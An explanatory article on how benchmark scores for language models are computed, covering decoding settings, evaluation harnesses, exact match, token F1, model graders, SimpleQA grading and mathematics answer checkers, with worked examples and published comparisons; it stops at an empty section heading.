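# Reporting benchmark scores for language models: pass@1, exact match, accuracy and greedy decoding

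## How a model's answers become a benchmark score

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers measure its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually a single percentage. Developers publish these percentages in tables for new models, under labels such as "accuracy", "exact match" or "pass@1". Readers use the tables to judge which model is better.

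A benchmark score depends on the model and on the people who run the benchmark, who decide how to generate the text, how many answers to collect per question, how to combine them, and what rule marks an answer correct. Labels such as "pass@1" and "exact match" describe these choices only in part, and two developers can use the same label for different choices. How much this distorts comparisons between models is an empirical question.

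### From probabilities to text

Models read and write tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far, a model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the function with an extra parameter, the temperature T:

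$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write an answer, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of France is" and its vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

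| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0 | at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| Nice | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

At temperature 1 the formula uses the logits as they are. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probability of Paris is 7.39/11.11. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which raises the top token's probability. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses the limit and puts all the probability on the top token.

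Greedy decoding, also called "temperature 0", takes the most probable next token at every step. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that random sampling turns into greedy search as the temperature approaches zero. Sampled decoding draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two attempts at the same question can differ.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable complete answer. Suppose the most probable first token has probability 0.6, but its best continuation has probability only 0.3. Together they have probability 0.18. Another first token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9 would give 0.36, but greedy decoding misses this pair because it chooses the more probable first token. Holtzman and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search over complete texts is computationally infeasible.

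Sampled decoding often comes with a second setting, top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, rescales them to sum to 1, and draws from that set. In the example, with p = 0.9 and temperature 1, Paris and Lyon together reach 0.910, so Nice drops out and the chances become 0.731 for Paris and 0.269 for Lyon. With p = 0.6, only Paris would remain, and the result would be the same as with greedy decoding. The cut-off is useful because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together carry enough probability to derail a long text.

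### One question in a harness

A harness is the software that gives a model the benchmark's questions, collects its answers and applies the scorer, the rule or program that marks an attempt correct or incorrect. Two of the best known are lm-eval, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The *Standard Scorers* page of Inspect's documentation gives an example benchmark with one question, where the input is "What is the capital of France?" and the target is "Paris".

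The harness first builds the prompt, which is the question plus any instructions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared the prompts that four harnesses use for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that all four were different. One ends with an instruction to think step by step, and another requires the last line of the response to be "Answer:" followed by a letter.

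Next, the model generates an attempt under some decoding settings. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0 in lm-eval (for models accessed over the internet), 0.5 in two other harnesses and 1.0 in a fourth. With these defaults, only lm-eval uses greedy decoding, while the other three use sampling.

The harness then extracts the answer from the attempt, often with a regular expression, a search pattern that can pick out, for example, the letter after "Answer:". If the pattern finds nothing, the attempt is normally marked incorrect. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* does this and keeps the attempt in the denominator, so a correct answer in the wrong format loses the point. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop lm-eval, warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that it is hard to separate following the format from correctness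 without the extraction code and the model's outputs.

The scorer compares what remains with the target. Suppose the target is "Paris" and the attempt reads "Paris is the capital of France". Inspect's "includes" scorer accepts it because the target appears somewhere in the text. The "match" scorer rejects it because, by default, the target must come at the end, and "exact" rejects it because the whole output must equal the target. If the model had written "The capital of France is Paris", both "includes" and "match" would accept it, and "exact" would still reject it.

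Finally, the harness averages the scores over questions. When a benchmark has several parts, there is more than one way to do this. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. Its official script averages over all questions, and Biderman and colleagues report that averaging the 57 subject scores instead changes the result by several percentage points.

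Some harnesses skip generation for multiple-choice questions. They compute the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and take the most probable option. The model writes no answer to extract, and temperature has no effect. This method can give a very different score from extracting written answers. On RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the audit *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when a regular expression extracted its written answers and 86.6% when the harness compared probabilities. This gap comes from one model on one benchmark and is probably near the extreme. The audit does not treat either score as the true one, since the two methods measure different interactions between model and evaluator.

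### The usual metric for each kind of benchmark

Most question-and-answer benchmarks belong to one of four families, and each family has a customary metric.

| Family | Examples | Usual metric | What the scorer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU, GPQA Diamond | Accuracy | The chosen option is the one in the answer key |
| Open-domain question answering | TriviaQA, SimpleQA | Exact match, or the share that a model grader accepts | The short answer agrees with a reference answer |
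| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | Exact match or accuracy on the final answer | The final number or expression equals the reference |
| Code | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | Pass@1 | The program passes a set of tests |

A model grader is a second language model that scores the answers. Developers don't always follow the custom described in the table, but it matches what researchers report. For example, *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists accuracy for a corrected version of MMLU, exact match for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and pass@1 for HumanEval.

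The different names suggest a larger difference than the arithmetic contains. Take N questions with one attempt each, and let s_i be 1 if the scorer accepts the attempt at question i and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The reading-comprehension dataset *SQuAD* (2016) defined exact match as the percentage of predictions that match any one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* defines accuracy as the proportion of answers that are correct. Pass@1 with a single attempt is the share of problems whose program passes the tests. All three follow the formula above. A model that gets 180 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right scores 90.9% under any of these names. The name only suggests whether the s_i came from comparing strings, checking an answer key or running tests.

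### Three choices behind one label

The hint is not reliable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, labels SimpleQA-Verified "EM" (exact match) in its table of base models, which have not yet had their final training, and "Pass@1" in its table of finished models. The second table labels MMLU-Pro "EM" and GPQA Diamond "Pass@1", although both are multiple-choice tests. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) still labels GPQA Diamond "Pass@1". The term was first used for code checked by unit tests, but these reports also apply it to tests that involve no code. Such a label combines three choices that are easier to understand separately.

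**The scorer determines what counts as correct**, and the choice of scorer can change which model ranks first. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gives an example from AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded attempts by AI agents at web tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts judge the attempts, but GPT-4o ranks first when another model, GPT-4o-mini, judges them.

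**How the attempts are combined.** Suppose five attempts at the France question end in Paris, Paris, Lyon, Nice and Marseille. Pass@1 uses the mean, which gives the question a score of 0.4. Pass@5 requires at least one correct attempt and gives 1, while pass^5 requires all five to be correct and gives 0. A majority vote gives 1, because Paris is the most frequent answer. Inspect's "mode" option takes the most common *score* instead of the most common answer, so it gives 0, because three of the five attempts are wrong. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service tasks, Huang found that pass@4 was 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than pass@1 for the same systems.

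This choice arises only when a model gets more than one attempt per question. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run benchmarks like GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. The average is still a pass@1 score, but it varies less than the score from a single run.

A pass@1 score can come from either sampled or greedy decoding. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who released HumanEval and made pass@k popular in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, sampled with top-p at 0.95 and tuned the temperature. For the 679-million-parameter model whose tuning they report, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1. Other researchers then began to use "pass@1" for a single greedy attempt as well. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) marked the greedy version with an asterisk, without which both kinds of score would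 be labeled "pass@1". On HumanEval, WizardCoder-CodeLlama scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling, even though the sampled score was the best from four temperatures. ChatGPT also scored 73.2% with greedy decoding, but its sampled score was 69.4%, almost eight points higher than WizardCoder-CodeLlama's.

Exact match can hide a decoding rule in the same way. Biderman and colleagues describe a version in lm-eval that checks, without generating text, whether each token of the reference answer is the model's most probable next token, given the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. An answer passes exactly when greedy decoding would reproduce the reference word for word, so the metric always measures performance at temperature 0.

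### When two scores are comparable

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that a number is meant to estimate. Huang applies the term to leaderboards and concludes that a ranking of models under one estimand is not evidence for the same ranking under another. Two benchmark scores are therefore comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, which requires at least the same questions, equivalent scorers and the same way of combining attempts.

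Decoding belongs on this list too, at least in part. With the same model in the three-token example, the probability of a correct attempt is 0.665 at temperature 1, 0.867 at temperature 0.5, and 1 under greedy decoding. If Lyon had the logit 2 and Paris the logit 1, greedy decoding would fail every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would still succeed in about a quarter of attempts. The probability that an attempt is correct is therefore defined only for a given temperature.

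Evaluators can have good reason to use different settings for different models, because models differ in the prompts and temperatures that suit them. Epoch AI describes a similar trade-off for agents, which work through a layer of prompts and tools called a scaffold. Using the same scaffold for every model is usually enough to compare them, but finding out how much the best systems can do requires testing the leading product built around each model. Either design is legitimate if the evaluator states which one produced the scores. If a difference in settings isn't reported, readers can't tell whether it favoured one model.

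Not every difference in settings changes the score. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, and with 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. This result may not hold for weaker models or agents, because gpt-oss is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer, and GPQA Diamond is simple to administer. Biderman and colleagues recommend the more cautious default of not copying a score from another paper into a comparison unless you can verify that the same code produced it, and clearly marking the score if copying is unavoidable.

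## What counts as correct in multiple-choice and open-domain question answering

Multiple-choice tests are marked against an answer key, so a lucky guess counts as correct. MMLU and GPQA offer four options per question, so random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 25%. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, offers up to ten options, which lowers this to about 10%. Guessing also raises the score of a model that can answer some of the questions. If a model reliably answers 40% of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55% with four options and 46% with ten.

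Evaluators have three main ways of reading a language model's choice from its probabilities or text: letter scoring, option-text scoring and written answers.

### Reading a choice from a model

In letter scoring, the harness gives the model the question with its labelled options and ends the prompt with "Answer:". It then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, ignoring all other tokens, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. In an invented example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the model's most probable next token is "Zygote", but the model still gets the point because the correct letter is the most probable of the four.

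Option-text scoring usually leaves the list of options out of the prompt and compares how probable each option's full text is as a continuation of the question. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so long options tend to lose to short ones. Evaluators often correct for this. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, lists four variants.

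Suppose a question asks what Earth's core is mostly made of, and two of the options are "magma" (one token) and "iron and nickel" (three tokens). The model gives "magma" a probability of 0.05 and "iron and nickel" a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04.

| Variant | Formula | magma | iron and nickel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ | −3.00 | −3.22 | magma |
| Per token | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ / number of tokens | −3.00 | −1.07 | iron and nickel |
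| Per character | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ / number of characters | −0.60 | −0.21 | iron and nickel |
| Relative to no question | $\ln \left( P(a \mid q) / P(a \mid u) \right)$ | 1.61 | 5.99 | iron and nickel |

Here a is the option, q is the question, and u is a prompt containing only "Answer:". The last row assumes that, after u, "magma" has a probability of 0.01 and "iron and nickel" 0.0001. This variant scores an option by how much more probable the question makes it, which helps when the correct answer is an unusual phrase.

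None of the four methods is best on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues tested them with 15 base models on ten benchmarks. Correcting for an answer's length in characters gave all 15 models their highest score on HellaSwag, which asks for the continuation of a short text. Correcting for an answer's probability without the question did the same on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

Scoring written answers depends on the extraction step described earlier, where an error can cause a right answer to be scored as wrong. The probability methods don't have this source of error. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) documents such inconsistencies in multiple-choice evaluation.

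Which method is suitable depends on the model. A weak base model often hasn't learned to answer a list of options with a letter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gu and colleagues found that the eight weakest of their 15 models were close to chance with letter scoring but above it with option-text scoring. Strong base models scored higher with letters. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with option texts. The better method can also change as a model trains. OLMo-7B-0424's letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had seen about 400 billion tokens, and later overtook its option-text score. *OLMES* therefore has evaluators run both methods and report the higher score.

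A benchmark's name doesn't show which scoring method the evaluators used. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge" (with 25 solved examples in the prompt), while the Open LLM Leaderboard reported 60.2% for the same model under the same name. Meta scored the letters of the answer options, and the leaderboard scored their text.

Written answers suit chat models because people use them this way, and because companies that sell access to closed models don't always reveal token probabilities. They matter even more for reasoning models, because letter scoring uses the token right after "Answer:", before the model has written the intermediate steps it was trained to rely on.

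### The two MMLU scores of LLaMA 65B

The best-known dispute over these methods arose in 2023, when users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B had a much lower MMLU score on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, used EleutherAI's harness at the time.

Hugging Face found that Meta's team had adapted the code of the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU. It then ran eight models through the original Berkeley code, Stanford's HELM harness, and EleutherAI's harness. All three implementations put five solved examples before each question, and their prompts differed only slightly. For instance, EleutherAI's harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

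The methods for reading the answer differed more. The original code used letter scoring. HELM let the model generate a token from its whole vocabulary and checked whether that token was the correct letter, so a model that generated "Zygote" would have been marked wrong. EleutherAI's harness kept the options in the prompt but compared the probabilities of the complete options, including both letter and text, such as "C. via hexokinase".

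| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B scored almost 15 points lower in EleutherAI's harness than with the original code, and the ranking of the models also changed. Falcon 40B was 7.8 points behind LLaMA 65B with the original code but 3.9 points ahead in EleutherAI's harness. Falcon 7B scored at chance level with the original code, almost ten points behind LLaMA 7B, but was slightly ahead of it in EleutherAI's harness.

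Scores from the original code and HELM differed by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models. With five examples in the prompt, it apparently mattered little whether the model could choose from four letters or from the whole vocabulary. Most of the gap to EleutherAI's harness probably came from scoring the full options, although the comparison doesn't separate this from the small differences in the prompts.

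Contributors to EleutherAI's harness changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face updated all the scores on the leaderboard. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) still cites the case to explain why its public database of evaluation results records the settings behind each score. The database keeps both LLaMA numbers as valid records. That seems right to me for anyone who collects scores, because neither harness made an arithmetic error.

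### Exact match and token F1

Open-domain questions have no answer options, so the scorer has to judge free text. The usual scoring rules come from SQuAD, where the model receives a passage that contains the answer. Researchers applied the same rules to Natural Questions, a set of real questions from people looking for information, and to TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites. In both, the model has to find or remember the answer without being given the right passage.

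Exact match scoring converts the model's answer and the reference answer to lower case and removes punctuation and articles, so "The Beatles." and "beatles" become the same string. The answer then scores 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 if they are not.

Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats both strings as unordered collections of words and counts the words they share. Precision P is the shared share of the model's answer, recall R is the shared share of the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

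$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama", exact match gives 0. Two of the three words in the answer are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the reference are in the answer, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. If there are several references, the scorer takes the highest F1. The benchmark score is the average over questions.

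F1 penalizes small additions less than exact match does, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Suppose the reference is "Barack Obama". The answer "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" has eight words after the clean-up, two of which are in the reference, so its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. The wrong answer "Michelle Obama" shares one of its two words with the reference and gets a higher F1 of 0.5.

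These rules suited older systems, which copied a few words from a passage, but chat models write sentences, add context and choose their own wording. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examines 493 answers that human judges accepted and exact match rejected. More than half had the same meaning as the reference. For example, one reference was "1995", and the model wrote that Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995. The clean-up can also cause a failure by removing the hyphen from "s-block", because "sblock" doesn't match "s block". In other cases the list of references was incomplete. Beijing was once called Jicheng, but the benchmark accepted only other former names.

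### The same answers under different scorers

Kamalloo and colleagues also measured how much this changes the comparison between systems. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia for passages before answering. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT, prompted once with only the question and once with 64 solved examples added. Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third person settled disagreements. They also had InstructGPT grade the answers, given the question and the reference answer.

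| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Model grader | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

By exact match, the two versions of InstructGPT came last. The human judges ranked the version with examples first and the one without them tied for fourth. The version with examples led by 2.7 points, or eight questions, so its first place is not secure, but its rise from eleventh is far too large to be noise. Across all 12 systems, the rank correlation with the human judges (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order) was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1 and 0.75 for the model grader.

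The InstructGPT grader often accepted wrong answers that contained unsupported claims. It ranked the version of InstructGPT without examples first, nine points ahead of the version given examples. The version without examples wrote longer answers, which often included extra claims. The judges rejected 86 of its answers, and 47 of these contained statements that the researchers couldn't trace to any source. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4, a stronger grader, accepted only nine.

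A more lenient string rule also narrows the gap between automatic and human scores. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, scored language models by checking whether a reference appears anywhere in the answer. They kept exact match for DPR + FiD, which writes short answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 61.8% under this string matching and 78.8% under human judgment. That 17-point gap is still large, but much smaller than the 59 points that InstructGPT lost under exact match. The effect on rankings was mild, although Wang and colleagues write that the rankings diverge significantly. On Natural Questions, DPR + FiD and ChatGPT swapped places, and on TriviaQA the order of the five systems was the same under both methods.

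Their model grader, GPT-3.5, was also less accurate on longer answers. On Natural Questions, its grades matched the human judgments for 93.6% of the short answers from DPR + FiD but only 69.5% of the longer answers from Bing Chat. Simple string matching gave the same grade as the human judges for 82.3% of the Bing Chat answers. In 2023, replacing string matching with a model grader could therefore make scores less accurate.

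Later graders are better. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, scored eight open models on four reading-comprehension benchmarks and, for 161 questions, compared the scores with human judgements of each answer. The average correlation with human judgements was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best grader, Qwen 2.5 72B. On the Quoref benchmark, Mixtral 8x7B ranked seventh of the eight models by exact match (13.9%) but third by the grader's scores (81.2%). The researchers found almost no sign that graders favoured answers they had generated themselves, perhaps because grading against a reference answer leaves little room for preference.

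The remaining errors depended on the type of answer. The correlation between the Qwen grader and the human judges was 0.90 for numbers but 0.35 for occupations. When the reference was "actor" and a model listed five professions, including actor, the grader accepted the answer and the human judge did not. It isn't obvious to me that the human was right, and such cases limit how well any scorer can do. Each answer in this study had only one human judge. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the two judges initially disagreed on 13.6% of the answers.

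Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer. *CLEV* (2025) found that the answers it accepts agree well with human judgement, and that its weakness is rejecting correct answers. Ho and colleagues make use of this by accepting every exact match and sending only the remaining answers to the grader, which gives nearly the same scores as grading everything.

### SimpleQA's three grades

OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be graded by a model. The benchmark has 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single, indisputable answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a prompted ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. The paper's example question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

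| Grade | Condition | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference, even with hedging | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Doesn't give the full reference but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The third grade separates questions a model declined from those it got wrong, which ordinary accuracy treats alike. The headline score can therefore be the share correct of all questions or of only those the model attempted. GPT-4o leads on the first measure, with 38.2% correct against 28.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4o declined only 1.0% of the questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0%. On attempted questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads, with 44.5% correct against less than 40% for GPT-4o.

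Wei and colleagues combine the two measures in an F-score, their harmonic mean. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n questions not attempted, it is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

This gives 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The formula has a loophole, since a model can raise its expected F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above roughly half its current F-score. This is because an attempt adds 2 to the denominator where a refusal adds 1, and a correct attempt also adds 2 to the numerator. For a model at 38.4, the threshold is about 19%.

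A fixed penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −9, a model has a positive total only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right. No model in the paper came close to 90%. The drawback is that the choice of penalty can determine which model scores highest.

The evidence on SimpleQA's grader is encouraging but limited. The researchers read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. In a second check, a human trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 answers as incorrect. Fifteen of those were correct, so the grader's errors lowered the trainer's score by 1.5 percentage points. In this second check, the researchers didn't look for errors among the answers that the grader accepted.

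Some of the grader's errors may come from its instructions. The prompt requires numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure, so 124k matches 120k but 113k does not. A later example in the same prompt accepts a height of 1.75 for a reference of 1.73 m, which this rule would reject.

Other evaluators use variants of this grading scheme. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't decide, and averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each response. *Cortex* (2026) keeps the three grades but tells its grader to mark incomplete answers as incorrect. Under the original prompt, a response that names one of Barack Obama's daughters and admits not knowing the other counts as not attempted. Two SimpleQA scores can therefore follow different rules even if both come from "three-way grading".

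The choice of grader also matters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models as graders on 1,994 items with three human annotations each. Half of the models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

### Dropping the options

Multiple-choice benchmarks no longer need to show the options if graders can reliably match a free answer to a reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping the options in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The model then sees only the question and writes an answer, and a grader checks whether it means the same as the correct option.

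Chandak and colleagues' main objection to multiple choice is that the options give away information about the answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones, and they seem easy to recognise. The experiment shows that the options contain clues to the answer, but Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that ordinary models use those clues when they can see the question.

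A second experiment tested whether multiple choice and free answers agree on individual questions. It used hard problems from MATH, where a rule-based program can check the final answer. Agreement was measured with Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Multiple choice reached 0.26 against the program's verdicts on the free answers, and most of the disagreements were questions that the model got right only when it could see the options. Option-text scoring without length correction reached 0.07, while a grader model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Grading accuracy depended heavily on having the reference answer. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with it and 0.72 without it.

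No program can check the answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions, so researchers graded responses from four models by hand. Recent model graders agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. Removing the answer options lowered GPQA Diamond scores by more than 20%, and the best model tested scored 60%. The rankings also changed, with Llama 4 Scout falling on GPQA Diamond, Gemma 3 27B falling on MMLU-Pro, and several of OpenAI's smaller chat models rising.

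These rankings apply only to a selected part of each benchmark. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following…"), and others have several good answers. Filtering out both kinds removed more than half of the questions and shifted the rest towards science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the grader, for instance by giving several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores too, as a check.

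Work from 2026 confirms that scores fall without options but is less clear about rankings. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without them on the same 200 questions. Giving half a point for partly correct answers raised the free-answer score to 55.0%, so the size of the gap depends on how strict the grader is. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) notes that the gap can also look larger than it is when the reference is just the text of the correct option, because a system that describes the right event in different words can lose credit. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on one day's news questions and found the same pattern in how the chatbots ranked.

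Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same score format sometimes ranked the models more alike than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. A model's rank on a multiple-choice test may therefore partly reflect how well it handles the format.

Scoring practice is changing slowly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed published benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their tasks and 17.1% used a model grader. Recent model reports still include MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond with their answer options, and the model usually writes out its answer. Some developers now use a grader to read these answers. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, uses one for MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA instead of extracting a letter with a pattern. Correct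 answers then don't lose points for unusual formatting, but the prompt still includes the options. Newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp use a grader to compare free-form answers with a reference answer.

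## What counts as correct in mathematics and code

Most benchmarks in mathematics and programming use a fixed program as the scorer, because a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and a computer can run code to see what it does. Scoring therefore looks easier than in open-domain question answering, but these scorers also make mistakes, some of which favour particular models.

### From whole numbers to boxed expressions

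GSM8K, OpenAI's set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, has the simplest rule, which is that a solution is correct if its final answer is right. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the answer is 6. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) generated one solution per problem at temperature 0 and scored it by this rule. They acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and these still count as correct. They also estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so even a perfect model might score slightly below 100%.

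The answers in MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, include fractions, roots and polynomials, which can be written in many equivalent ways. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) handles this partly by making the reference answers uniform, with simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing degree. Each answer is inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX, so the scorer can find it. The scorer then ignores spaces and units, treats common variants of a number as equal, and compares the strings.

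Without such rules, a string comparison would reject "0.5" when the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX code for one half. Hendrycks and colleagues expected their rules to cover nearly all equivalent answers, but later models wrote many variants that the rules did not cover.

AIME, an American school competition, avoids most of this because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A scorer only has to handle details such as a leading zero or a full stop after the number. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems, allows more complicated mathematical objects as answers. The model submits its answer in a form that Python can read, and a program checks the answer but not the reasoning, as with the older benchmarks.

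### How symbolic checkers work

A symbolic checker finds the answer in the response, converts it into a mathematical object, and compares that object with the reference. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, describes an early version. The solved examples in the prompt end with "The final answer is ANSWER. I hope it is correct." The software looks for this sentence in the response, cleans up the answer, and uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to test whether it is equivalent to the reference. SymPy raised accuracy on MATH by only about 1% over string matching, so most of Minerva's correct answers already matched as text.

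Hugging Face used the same sentence and library for its Open LLM Leaderboard, where they worked much less well. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at all three steps.

| Step | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's `\frac{1}{9}`" | The required sentence is missing |
| Finding the answer | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | The required sentence is missing |
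| Converting it | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | No support for intervals |
| Converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | The converter returned only 0 |
| Comparing | 1/3 and 0.333333 | No rounding |
| Comparing | k = 1 and 1 | No support for variable assignments |

Hugging Face replaced this scorer with its own checker, Math-Verify. It finds answers in boxes and in ordinary sentences, and it can convert sets, intervals and matrices. It also compares numerical values, so `\frac{1}{2}` and 0.5 count as the same number.

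Some researchers still write their own checkers. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper on a new decoding method, takes the text after "The final answer is" and compares it with the reference, first as a string and then as a decimal number. The search pattern printed in the paper cuts the answer off at the first full stop, so if applied literally, it shortens "The final answer is 0.5" to "0" before the comparison.

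### Errors that change the ranking

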